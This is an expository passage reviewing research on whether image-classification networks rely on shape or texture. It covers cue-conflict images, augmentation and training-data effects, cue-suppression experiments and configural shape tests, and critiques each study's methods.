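The two pictures in a hybrid differ in scale, and both can show a complete object with its own shape. If we combined a blurred cat with the fine detail of an elephant, the elephant's trunk and legs would appear as thin lines, so a classifier that answered "elephant" could be using shape. In the cat with elephant skin, by contrast, the elephant supplies no outline, and both cues include coarse and fine detail. The cat's contour is partly a sharp edge, and the skin contributes an overall grey as well as fine cracks.

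Using a close-up of elephant skin for the fine detail would remove the elephant's outline. But the cat would then be blurred, without sharp contours, so the image would put shape at a disadvantage.

Viewing distance also matters much more for hybrids, so a person may give two different answers to the same hybrid at different distances without any change in preference. A network has no viewing distance, but shrinking the image before classification has a similar effect because it discards fine detail. Hybrids are therefore well suited to testing which scale of detail a classifier uses, but a result would be hard to interpret if the image size were not reported.

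### The constructions compared

| Construction | What carries the two labels | What it controls | What it loses | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style transfer (standard set) | Contours; pattern and colour over the whole frame | Both labels come from the same 16 classes | Separate control of each cue; a clear background | People go by shape, most ImageNet CNNs by texture |
| Filled silhouette | Outline; pattern inside it | Exact outline, original texture, plain background | Inner contours and shading | People go by shape; CNNs prefer texture less strongly, and VGG-19 often names neither |
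| Glass figurine | Form; material | Real objects and lighting | Separate control of the cues; all materials but glass | Networks often name glass vessels |
| Navon figure | Large letter; small letters | Same alphabet for both cues | Natural surfaces; ImageNet labels | People process the large letter faster; CNNs can learn either |
| Flat 3D model | Outline; pattern inside it | Viewpoint; same outline as the shaded version | Shading and inner contours | Networks name shape in 35% of images and texture in 27% |
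| Shaded 3D model | Outline and shading; pattern | Shading separately from pattern | Natural backgrounds; patterns that follow the surface | Shape answers rise to 46%, texture answers fall to 19% |
| Scene arranged by ControlNet | Layout; content of the scene | Target shape and scene description | A single texture; a second object class | Most models name the shape in 10–30% of images |
| Hybrid image | Coarse detail; fine detail | The scale of each picture | The separation of shape from texture | People's answers change with viewing distance |

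## What makes a network prefer one cue?

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 mostly classifies the standard cue-conflict images by texture. This might be due to how CNNs work, to the task of predicting ImageNet's labels, or to the photographs in ImageNet. Researchers can't separate these explanations using ordinary photographs, because nobody controls how much shape and texture those contain. They have therefore trained networks on simple drawings, conflict images and altered photographs, and measured how the preference changes.

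### Ten features in a tournament

Wolff and Wolff drew ten simple features on black: three shapes (a square, a triangle and a plus), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four colours, each filling a circle. Each pair of features forms a class, which gives 45 classes. They divided these into nine sets of five, so that every feature appears exactly once per set.

They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each set, with 300 images per class. One set might look like this (the grouping is invented):

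| Class | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | Plus, wavy texture |
| 2 | Blue circle, triangle |
| 3 | Red circle, banded texture |
| 4 | Green circle, square |
| 5 | Yellow circle, blocky texture |

After training, the network classifies 100 images of each of the 45 combinations. Five combinations are its own classes, and the other 40 are conflicts. An image with a plus and a blue circle is a conflict, because the plus belongs to class 1 and the blue circle to class 2. If the network answers "class 1", the plus wins. If it answers "class 2", the blue circle wins, and any other answer counts for neither. A feature's preference score is

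$$\text{preference}=\frac{\text{images for which the network names the feature's class}}{\text{images that contain the feature}}$$

Each feature occurs in nine of the 45 combinations, so the plus appears in 900 of this network's images. If the network answers "class 1" for 540 of them, the plus scores 60%. Random guessing among five classes would give every feature 20%. Wolff and Wolff combined the results from all nine sets and averaged them over five training runs.

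A feature can lose a cue conflict for two reasons. The network may have learned the plus but given more weight to the blue circle, or it may never have learned the plus because the wavy texture was enough to identify class 1. Using all nine sets makes the ranking fairer, because the plus is paired with a different feature in each.

### More pixels, less variation

In the main experiment, one shape, one texture and one colour had many pixels, another three features had few, and the remaining four were in between. The network's preference for a feature rose roughly linearly with its number of pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the ranking reversed. Size explained every preference they saw for shape, texture or colour, and they concluded that a CNN treats the three types of feature as equivalent.

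They then kept the number of pixels constant and changed the blue circle in other ways:

- They varied its hue at random from image to image. The more it varied, the less the network preferred it.
- They shifted its colour towards that of the green circle. Preference fell for both circles, because each now said less about its class.
- They left it out of some of its class's training images, which also lowered the preference for it.

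Wolff and Wolff summarise this in a formula where preference equals signal (the number of pixels) minus noise (variation, overlap and predictivity). The terms have no common unit and no weights, so the formula can't produce a number. They also subtract predictivity, but presumably mean a lack of it, because their own experiment shows that networks prefer more predictive features.

Their result makes it less likely that CNNs have a strong built-in preference for texture. But they used three or four examples of each type and one small network, so they could easily have missed a weak preference. The colours also fill a circle, so they have an outline, and the two features in an image are separate items, whereas a cat's shape and fur belong to the same object. The shape of a photographed cat could mean its contour pixels or the whole cat, so the pixel rule doesn't predict which cue a network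 will learn from photographs.

A network can also rely on a very small cue over a large one. Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, added one pixel to each photograph in a ten-class collection. All images of a class had the pixel in the same position and colour. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 then classified test images with the right pixel almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell to chance without the pixel, and to zero with another class's pixel. The networks had learned to rely on one pixel out of 50,176, even though they started with features learned from ImageNet.

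In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. VGG-16 learned to classify the other seven with almost 90% accuracy from the photographs' ordinary content, but still depended on the pixel for the three that had it.

Wolff and Wolff suggest an explanation based on a similar test with handwritten digits. The extra pixel never varies, whereas people write a seven in different ways. When the researchers trained a network only on digits close to the average for their class, it learned the digits and began to ignore the pixel. A cue's consistency can therefore matter more than its size.

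This might explain the preference for texture in photographs. A cat's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle, while its fur looks much the same from most sides. But neither study measured how much shape and texture vary in ImageNet.

### Teaching a network one cue

Another way to look for a built-in preference is to test whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on conflict images, with either the shape's class or the texture's class as the correct label. They varied the amount of training data and tracked accuracy on held-out images.

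On the Navon figures, both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned it with less data and in less time. So that the networks couldn't simply memorise combinations, the researchers kept some letters out of training. When the large letter was the answer, for instance, the test figures used three letters as the small ones that the network hadn't seen in that role.

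They are more cautious about their results on the standard set. They also trained a version of Brendel and Bethge's patch network, whose patches are only 17 pixels wide. It learned texture better than shape on both sets, which suggests that naming the shape requires information from larger areas.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that the preference for texture comes from training on ImageNet and not from the way CNNs learn. The experiment shows that CNNs can learn shape, but only one cue at a time predicted the label. In photographs, both cues predict the label, and a network that can learn shape may still learn texture first. The tournament of simple features covers this case, because both features predict the class, but it used only drawings.

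### How cropping favours texture

Training programs usually alter each photograph at random, which is known as augmentation. The standard version cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to a fixed size. The smallest square crop of a square photograph is only about 28% as wide as the original. It might show a patch of a cat's flank, and training with the label "cat" would then reward the network for recognising fur.

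Hermann and colleagues compared this with training on the centre of each photograph:

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

All four networks had a higher shape bias and gave more shape answers when trained on centre crops than with random crops. ResNet-50's shape match rose from 11.7% to 16.3%. Centre crops also make the training images less varied, which might have caused part of the change. But raising the minimum size of random crops in steps from 8% to 64% also increased ResNet-50's shape bias, which suggests that crop size matters. Cropping explains only part of the preference for texture, because all four networks still classified images mostly by texture when trained on centre crops.

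### From 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting photographs

The researchers next tried augmentations that make texture or colour less reliable. Colour distortion randomly changes a picture's colours, blur removes fine detail, and added noise covers it up. Applying any one of these to about half of the images raised ResNet-50's shape bias by roughly 6 to 11 points. Rotating the images by quarter turns had no such effect.

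They then added the changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes from all the rows above it. The third-class share can be calculated from the two match columns.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape match | Texture match | Third-class answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% |
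| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% |
| + distortions on 75% of images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

Shape answers more than tripled, texture answers fell by more than half, and the share of answers naming a third class ended almost where it started. So the higher ratio reflects a real shift from texture to shape, unlike with Sobel filtering. The biggest single step, almost 13 points, came from using larger crops.

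The match and bias figures in the blur row are identical to those Hermann and colleagues report elsewhere for noise alone. One of the two rows may contain a copying error, so the separate effects of blur and noise are less certain than the overall rise.

These results fit the tournament of simple features, where networks preferred a cue less as it became more variable. Distorting colours and fine detail makes them less reliable for identifying the class, while the outline stays mostly intact. The final network has the same architecture as an ordinary ResNet-50 and learned from the same photographs and labels, so neither the architecture nor the labels force a CNN to rely on texture.

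### Training objective and architecture

ImageNet's labels might still contribute to a preference for texture. Many dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network may need to learn about fur to tell them apart. Hermann and colleagues tested this idea with networks that learn without labels. Both ResNet-50 and AlexNet had a higher shape bias after learning to detect rotation than after ordinary training. The researchers suggest this is because a texture that looks the same at any angle is useless for detecting rotation.

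Learning without labels doesn't always raise shape bias. ResNet-50 scored 14.4% when trained with the Exemplar method, which groups altered copies of the same picture, compared with 21.9% after ordinary training. SimCLR, a similar method, raised the score to 37.0%, but it also distorts colours and blurs the images. ResNet-50 trained on labels with the same augmentations reached 40.4%, so the augmentations can account for SimCLR's whole advantage over ordinary training. The final classifiers in all these networks were still trained on ImageNet's labels.

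Changing the architecture had modest effects. Among 16 networks trained with the same settings, those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to have a higher shape bias. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system had shape biases from 14.9% to 36.7%. CORnet-S, which best matches measurements of brains and behaviour, scored only 20.3%.

Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that vision transformers use to combine information, lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Attention itself is therefore unlikely to explain why some vision transformers score higher. However, attention in this network covered only areas of seven by seven positions, a much shorter reach than in a transformer.

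Texture-biased networks also retain much information about shape until late in processing. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of AlexNet's last convolutional stage. The classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of held-out standard images and the texture in 65.6%. Shape became harder to decode from the later layers, so part of the preference for texture seems to arise when the network turns its features into an answer.

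### Stylized-ImageNet

Distortion makes texture less reliable, but texture can also be replaced. Geirhos and colleagues did this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph was repainted once in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A photograph of a lemur may have the brushstrokes of a landscape. The choice of painting has nothing to do with the class, so the painting's texture can't help predict the label.

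The method, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), adjusts the responses of each filter in a trained network. If $x$ is a filter's response at one position in the photograph, the new response is

$$x'=\sigma_p\,\frac{x-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\mu_p$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses over the photograph, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the same measures for the painting. Suppose a filter has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the photograph, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the painting. A response of 3 then becomes 7. Strong responses stay strong relative to their neighbours, which preserves the layout. A second network converts the adjusted responses back into a picture.

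This takes a single pass through the networks, so it is fast enough for more than a million photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also wanted the training images to come from a different algorithm than the test images, so that the result wouldn't depend on one method of style transfer.

Training patch networks on both collections tested whether the repainting had removed local cues. With patches nine pixels wide, the right class was among the top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of repainted ones. A full ResNet-50 dropped much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. The patch network's 10.0% is still above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so tiny patches of the repainted images contain some evidence about the class.

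ResNet-50's shape bias on the standard set was 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the new images reversed a preference it already had. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's images cause the preference for texture.

The experiment shows that the same architecture can prefer either cue. The size of the change is harder to interpret, because the training images and the test images both come from style transfer. The standard set uses a different algorithm from AdaIN, but a network trained on over a million repainted photographs may still have learned to ignore the kind of surface that style transfer produces. This would explain why a network trained on stylised images had hardly any advantage on Cutler and colleagues' shaded 3D models. But training on Stylized-ImageNet did lead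 to more shape answers on the filled silhouettes, which involve no style transfer.

### Conflict images with two labels

Stylized-ImageNet makes texture useless, which is a drawback for classes that differ mainly in texture. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, tried to make networks use both cues. They combined random pairs of training photographs by AdaIN, for example the shape of a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and gave the result a mixed label:

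$$\tilde y=\gamma\,y_s+(1-\gamma)\,y_t$$

Here $y_s$ is the shape parent's label and $y_t$ is the texture parent's label. With $\gamma=0.8$, the value used in the paper, the target for the example is 80% chimpanzee and 20% lemon. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 rewards only shape, and setting it to 0 rewards only texture.

The usual training loss for such a target is

$$L=-\gamma\ln p_s-(1-\gamma)\ln p_t$$

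where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the network's probabilities for the two parents. If the network gives 98% to chimpanzee and 1% to lemon, the loss is about 0.94. At 80% and 20%, it reaches its minimum of about 0.50. The network therefore can't do well by recognising the chimpanzee and ignoring the lemon.

Li and colleagues trained each network on these images together with the original photographs. They tested the result on sketches and on photographs of textures, not on the standard cue-conflict set. ResNet-50 classified this share of the sketches correctly:

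| Labels for the conflict images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| No conflict images | 23.8% |
| Texture only | 24.3% |
| Shape only | 27.9% |
| Mixed, 80% shape | 28.4% |

The texture test used networks whose last layer had been retrained to name textures. Networks trained on mixed labels did about as well as those trained on texture labels or on photographs alone, and better than those trained on shape labels. Mixed labels therefore improved the use of shape without an obvious loss for texture. All three conflict conditions used the same images, so the differences between them must come from the labels.

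The effect on sketches is fairly small, perhaps because of how the networks rescaled their internal responses. A network normally does this using statistics collected during training. Li and colleagues kept separate statistics for photographs and conflict images, and used only the photograph statistics in their tests.

Li and colleagues chose the value of 0.8 for its accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet, so it isn't a natural balance between the cues either. They call the resulting network "debiased", but without a score on conflict images, we don't know whether it would choose the shape and texture classes about equally often.

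### Training that follows the development of human sight

Newborns start learning to see with blurred vision and much less sensitivity to contrast and colour than adults have. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this by altering the training images according to a simulated age, from birth to 25 years. They based the changes on published measurements of people's sight at different ages.

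Blur represents poor acuity. For an image $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $x$, where normal adult sight is 1, the width of the blur in pixels is

$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}$$

An image 100 pixels wide gets a blur of four pixels at an acuity of 20/600, but only about 0.13 pixels with normal sight, which is hardly noticeable.

For contrast, the program splits the image into waves of different widths and directions, and removes those weaker than a threshold:

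$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

$P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest wave, $t$ is the age in months, and $C_t$ is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how high the threshold starts and how quickly it falls. With $\beta=0.0001$ and a sensitivity of zero, the threshold removes every wave weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one. At full sensitivity, the threshold is zero and removes nothing.

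Colour is a simple mixture. If $S_t$ is the colour sensitivity at age $t$, the image is

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}}+S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

The researchers trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday classes, and on a smaller version of it. All networks trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the images, and all tests used sharp images in full colour. The three main versions differ in how many months of development each epoch represents. At one month per epoch, the simulated childhood lasts for all of training. At four months, it ends after 75 epochs.

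| Training | Shape bias, smaller collection | Shape bias, full ecoset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 32% | 34% |
| Four months per epoch | 73% | 70% |
| Two months per epoch | 82% | 83% |
| One month per epoch | 94% | 90% |

The highest scores are in the range Lu and colleagues give for people. But they are medians of the class scores, so they aren't directly comparable with Hermann and colleagues' pooled 62.2%.

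Lu and colleagues chose the three versions after trying various settings on the smaller collection and comparing shape bias with accuracy. Choosing them this way could have inflated the scores in the first column, but the same settings gave similar results on full ecoset. The schedule also raised shape bias with ImageNet photographs, in eight other architectures including vision transformers, and in networks that learned without labels. This again suggests that the training images matter more than the architecture or the objective.

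The developmental networks scored higher than all the other models in the comparison, including CNNs, vision transformers, networks trained without labels, and vision-language models. Lu and colleagues reused Gavrikov and colleagues' results for the vision-language models, and they don't list image generators, which had already matched the human score, among the groups of models they compared.

The training involves no style transfer, so familiarity with stylised images can't explain the high scores. The gain also extends to a different kind of picture. Lu and colleagues tested the networks on IllusionBench, where a scene such as a forest forms the shape of an object. Their most shape-biased network, trained on ImageNet photographs, named the shape in only 36.2% of these images, but that compares with 8.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised images.

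Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some of the schedule's changes, at two months per epoch, to find out which ones matter. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, blur with colour 44%, contrast alone 73%, and all three together 85%. They explain that strong waves mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry texture, so the contrast threshold removes texture in particular. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the difference between 41% and 44% may be chance, but the effect of contrast is too large to dismiss as chance.

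The order of the changes also mattered. A network trained on the same range of alterations, but with the simulated ages shuffled, ended up with a lower shape bias than one trained in chronological order. With chronological training, the preference for shape appeared by a simulated age of about 20 months and persisted as the images became sharper. What a network learns first may therefore affect which cue it prefers later, even when fine texture is available.

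## Does preference under conflict show what a network relies on in ordinary images?

A network can follow texture in most conflicts and still recognise most objects without their texture. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) found an example in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, had a shape bias of 34.8% on the standard cue-conflict images, so it named the texture parent almost twice as often as the shape parent. When the researchers removed most of the texture from ordinary photographs, its accuracy fell from 99.6% to 83.8%. This drop of about 16 percentage points measures the network's reliance on texture, whereas shape bias measures its preference when the two cues conflict.

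A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a network adds up points for each class. An object's shape gives its class 2 points, its texture gives 3, and in an ordinary photograph no wrong class gets more than 1. The network then classifies a cat in elephant skin as an elephant, by 3 points to 2, and its shape bias across all classes is 0%. But in an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points without the fur and 3 without the shape. Either is enough to win, so the network needs only one of the two cues.

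Conversely, a network may classify by shape whenever it sees a clock covered in dog fur, but need the fur to tell apart two breeds of dog with the same outline.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance directly, in people and in networks. They collected 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday classes, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Besides the original, each photograph had four altered versions:

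- **Without global shape:** they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 patches, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled them.
- **Without local shape:** they did the same with 6 by 6 patches, each about 37 pixels wide.
- **Without texture:** they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour. This smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges.
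- **Without colour:** they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw only one version of every photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled picture from having seen the original. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. Both people and networks were measured by relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly, so a relative accuracy of 28% means it got about 26% of the altered pictures right.

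| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
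| Swin transformer | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The loss of local shape reduced every observer's accuracy the most. It reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by almost three quarters, while the loss of texture reduced it by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-trained CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

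The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% must come from training. But modern training isn't enough, since EfficientNet also had an elaborate training programme and kept only 24%. The vision transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, which counts against the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented than CNNs.

### How much of each cue is really gone?

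The comparison of 80% with 28% is fair only if the filter removes about as much texture as the shuffling removes shape. Burgert and colleagues checked this on 800 ImageNet photographs. They measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the share of fine detail, and shape by how well the edges matched those of the original. On a scale where the original scores 1, the filtered photographs scored 0.52 for texture, while those shuffled in a 6-by-6 grid scored 0.18 for shape. The filter is therefore much milder than the shuffling, and a network that loses little from it may still be using the texture that remains.

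The formula caps the texture score at 1, so the score of exactly 1.00 for shuffled pictures doesn't show that shuffling left texture unchanged. Shuffling creates hard edges where patches meet. Both texture measures respond to such edges, and the cap would hide any increase they caused.

These edges matter to the networks. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original:

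| Network, 8-by-8 grid | Seams only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling hurts performance far more than the seams do, so the seams can't explain the whole effect. But for the basic ResNet-50, the seams alone do about half as much harm as full shuffling, even with every part of the object still in place. Some of this harm may occur because the seams interrupt contours.

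Modern training often includes pictures with a rectangle erased or replaced by part of another photograph. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that training on such pictures could make shuffled ones less unfamiliar. The modern ResNet-50 handled the seams of an 8-by-8 grid no better than the basic one, so familiarity with straight edges is an unlikely explanation. The modern network may have learned to recognise objects from separate pieces.

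The scoring also widened the gap between people and networks. A network's answer counted as correct only if the correct class received more than 50% of the probability. If the most probable class counts as the answer instead, ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75% without local shape, nearly the same as people, and the basic ResNet-50 keeps 36%.

The choice of photographs probably made texture seem less necessary. Pictures that a ResNet-50 classifies with high confidence tend to contain plenty of evidence, and 16 broad classes are easy to tell apart. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's relative accuracy averaged 62% without texture and 24% without local shape. Removing local shape still lowered accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of the classes, but the loss of almost two fifths without texture shows that the network relies on it substantially.

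### Is "local shape" another name for texture?

The filter mainly removes fine detail. It keeps edges with strong contrast, including many surface markings, such as a zebra's stripes. Shuffling breaks up anything wider than about 37 pixels, whether a dog's face or a large wrinkle in an elephant's skin. Geirhos and colleagues would count such wrinkles as texture, but if a network needs them, the suppression experiment will treat the effect as a loss of local shape.

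Shuffling also removes other information, none of which is the shape of a part. The object no longer sits in the middle of the picture, its boundary with the background is gone, and contours stop at every seam.

Yet local shape must involve more than texture. A pattern that repeats within a patch survives shuffling. Corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall all have such patterns, and they are among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape. If ResNet-50 recognised most classes by small repeating patterns, shuffling would affect its accuracy on the other classes just as little. For most classes, the network evidently needs larger pieces that don't repeat, such as a face or a wheel.

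The study's title, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, still claims too much. The original claim was about which cue a network follows when cues conflict, and an experiment without conflicts can't refute it. Under the texture hypothesis, texture also matters more to a CNN than an object's global shape. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without texture and 17% without global shape, which fits that hypothesis slightly better than its opposite.

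The results undermine a common inference from the cue-conflict test, that a texture-biased CNN responds to little besides texture. ResNet-50 recognised most of the 16 classes after heavy smoothing, and it failed when the pieces became small.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the suppression with five collections each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. They used a ResNet-50 with basic training throughout. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they corrected for guessing:

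$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

With five classes, chance is 20%. A drop from 90% to 55% then gives a relative accuracy of 35/70, or 50%.

On everyday photographs, shuffling reduced accuracy the most. When the researchers removed two cues at once, the networks were most accurate with only shape left, less accurate with only texture, and almost never correct with only colour.

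The medical networks depended heavily on colour, except with chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the images reduced accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells but little for retinas and skin lesions. Some of these networks were inaccurate even on unaltered images. The one for retinas had an accuracy of only 44%, averaged over its classes, so its relative accuracy is measured over a narrow range.

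Smoothing and greyscale conversion both caused large losses on all five collections of satellite and aerial images, while shuffling mattered less than it did for photographs. A field looks much the same after shuffling, and a residential area is still a collection of roofs. But a house seen from above may be only a few pixels wide, so smoothing may have erased small shapes along with surface patterns.

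Earlier training changed these profiles. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 7% more from shuffling and up to 20% less from removing texture or colour. So the kind of image a network works on doesn't fully determine which cues it uses.

### Shape-only and texture-only photographs

Heinert and colleagues split each photograph into two pictures, one with mainly shape and one with mainly texture. For the shape picture, they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour through the image in many small steps. Colour spreads freely along an edge, but the rate across it is

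$$g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+|\nabla u|^2/\kappa^2}}$$

where $|\nabla u|$ is how steeply the slightly blurred image changes at that point and $\kappa$ is a constant. In a flat area, $g$ is 1 and colour spreads in all directions. At an edge ten times as steep as $\kappa$, it is about 0.1. After 16,384 steps, fur and grain have dissolved into smooth areas, but the strong contours remain.

To make the texture picture, the researchers divided the image into irregular cells by choosing 32 random points and assigning each pixel to the nearest one. They then filled each cell with a piece from a random place in the same photograph.

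Let $Q_S$ and $Q_T$ be a network's accuracy on the shape and texture pictures, and $\bar Q_S$ and $\bar Q_T$ the averages over all tested networks. The score is

$$S=\frac{Q_S/\bar Q_S}{Q_S/\bar Q_S+Q_T/\bar Q_T}$$

Dividing by the averages compensates for one kind of picture being harder, but it also sets 50% at the balance of the average network in the comparison. ConvNeXt-L scores 56% with this step and would score 46% without it, so it counts as shape-biased only relative to the other networks.

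| Network | Accuracy, shape only | Accuracy, texture only | Decomposition score | Cue-conflict shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 23% | 77% | 30% | 12% |
| ResNet-101 | 33% | 85% | 36% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84% | 97% | 56% | 35% |
| EVA02-L (vision transformer) | 92% | 99% | 58% | 54% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80% | 76% | 61% | 56% |

ConvNeXt-L recognised slightly more of the shape pictures than CLIP did, yet had a much lower cue-conflict shape bias. ConvNeXt-L was also far better with texture. A low shape bias can therefore reflect unusually good use of texture rather than poor use of shape.

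Heinert and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.905 between the decomposition score and the cue-conflict shape bias across 43 classification networks. Preference and ability thus tend to go together, though individual networks depart from the trend. The study also tested 23 networks that label every pixel of a scene, but these have no cue-conflict score.

This correlation depends heavily on how one makes the texture pictures. It was 0.905 with irregular cells, but fell to 0.268 with a shuffled grid of 8 by 8 square patches and to −0.296 with diamond-shaped patches of similar size. The researchers chose irregular cells after comparing several such methods, so 0.905 may be somewhat inflated. Accuracy on the shape pictures alone correlated even more strongly, at 0.925, so the texture pictures contribute nothing to the agreement.

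Shuffling also gives unstable results. Across all 43 networks, mean accuracy was 69% with square patches but only 34% with diamonds. Changing the direction of the cuts can apparently halve a network's accuracy, even though the pieces of the object are about the same size.

The two suppression experiments disagree about which cue matters more. The basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a bilateral filter removed texture, but only 28% when local shape was disrupted using 37-pixel patches. ResNet-101, a deeper version, classified only 33% of pictures correctly when diffusion removed texture, but 85% when the pictures were divided into irregular cells and mixed up. The cells average about 40 pixels across in a 224-pixel image, hardly more than the patches, but diffusion removes far more texture than the bilateral filter, which helps to explain the disagreement. Which cue a CNN seems to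 rely on more therefore depends on how thoroughly an experiment removes each one.

The results for networks that label every pixel also changed with the images. On street scenes, for example, Mask2Former scored 57% with a Swin transformer and 48% with a ResNet-101. On a more varied collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, it scored 50% with the Swin transformer and 52% with the ResNet-101.

### The same patches in two arrangements

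Accuracy on shape pictures can come from small parts as well as from the whole object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made images that a classifier can't recognise by their parts alone. Each image consists of 16 square patches, which form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

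A diffusion model produces both pictures together. At each step, it predicts the noise once for the first arrangement and once for the second. The program rearranges the second prediction to match the order of the first, adds the two and updates the image. The patches gradually come to fit both animals. The set has 72 such pairs from nine animal classes, all in the style of a black painting on a grey background.

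The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both animals correctly. Random guessing among nine classes gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignores the arrangement assigns both pictures to the same class, so it gets at most one of each pair right and scores zero. Weakening a network's response to texture can't by itself raise this score, though it can raise the cue-conflict shape bias.

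| Network | Configural shape score |
|---|---|
| Patch network, patches up to 33 pixels wide | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained on captions | 77.8% |

Of 86 networks, the highest-scoring were transformers trained on captions or without labels, and they scored close to humans. SigLIP and the label-trained ViT have the same basic architecture and similar ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), so networks with similar accuracy on photographs can differ greatly in their use of arrangement.

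New small features appear where patches meet, and a network might use these instead of the whole animal. The patch network can detect such features but hardly anything larger, and it named both animals in only four pairs. This rules out very small features at the seams, but not medium-sized ones, such as an ear that spans two patches.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2 while it processed the images. The score dropped sharply when each patch was limited to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it was limited to more distant ones. The label-trained ViT depended less on distant patches. These results are good evidence that DINOv2 combines information across the whole picture.

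Low scores are harder to interpret because the images are paintings. If a network gets each picture right independently with probability $p$, its expected score is $p^2$, so a score of 16.7% would correspond to recognising about 41% of the single pictures. ResNet-50, which was trained only on ImageNet, may have failed partly because of the painting style, while the training data for the networks trained on captions probably included many paintings.

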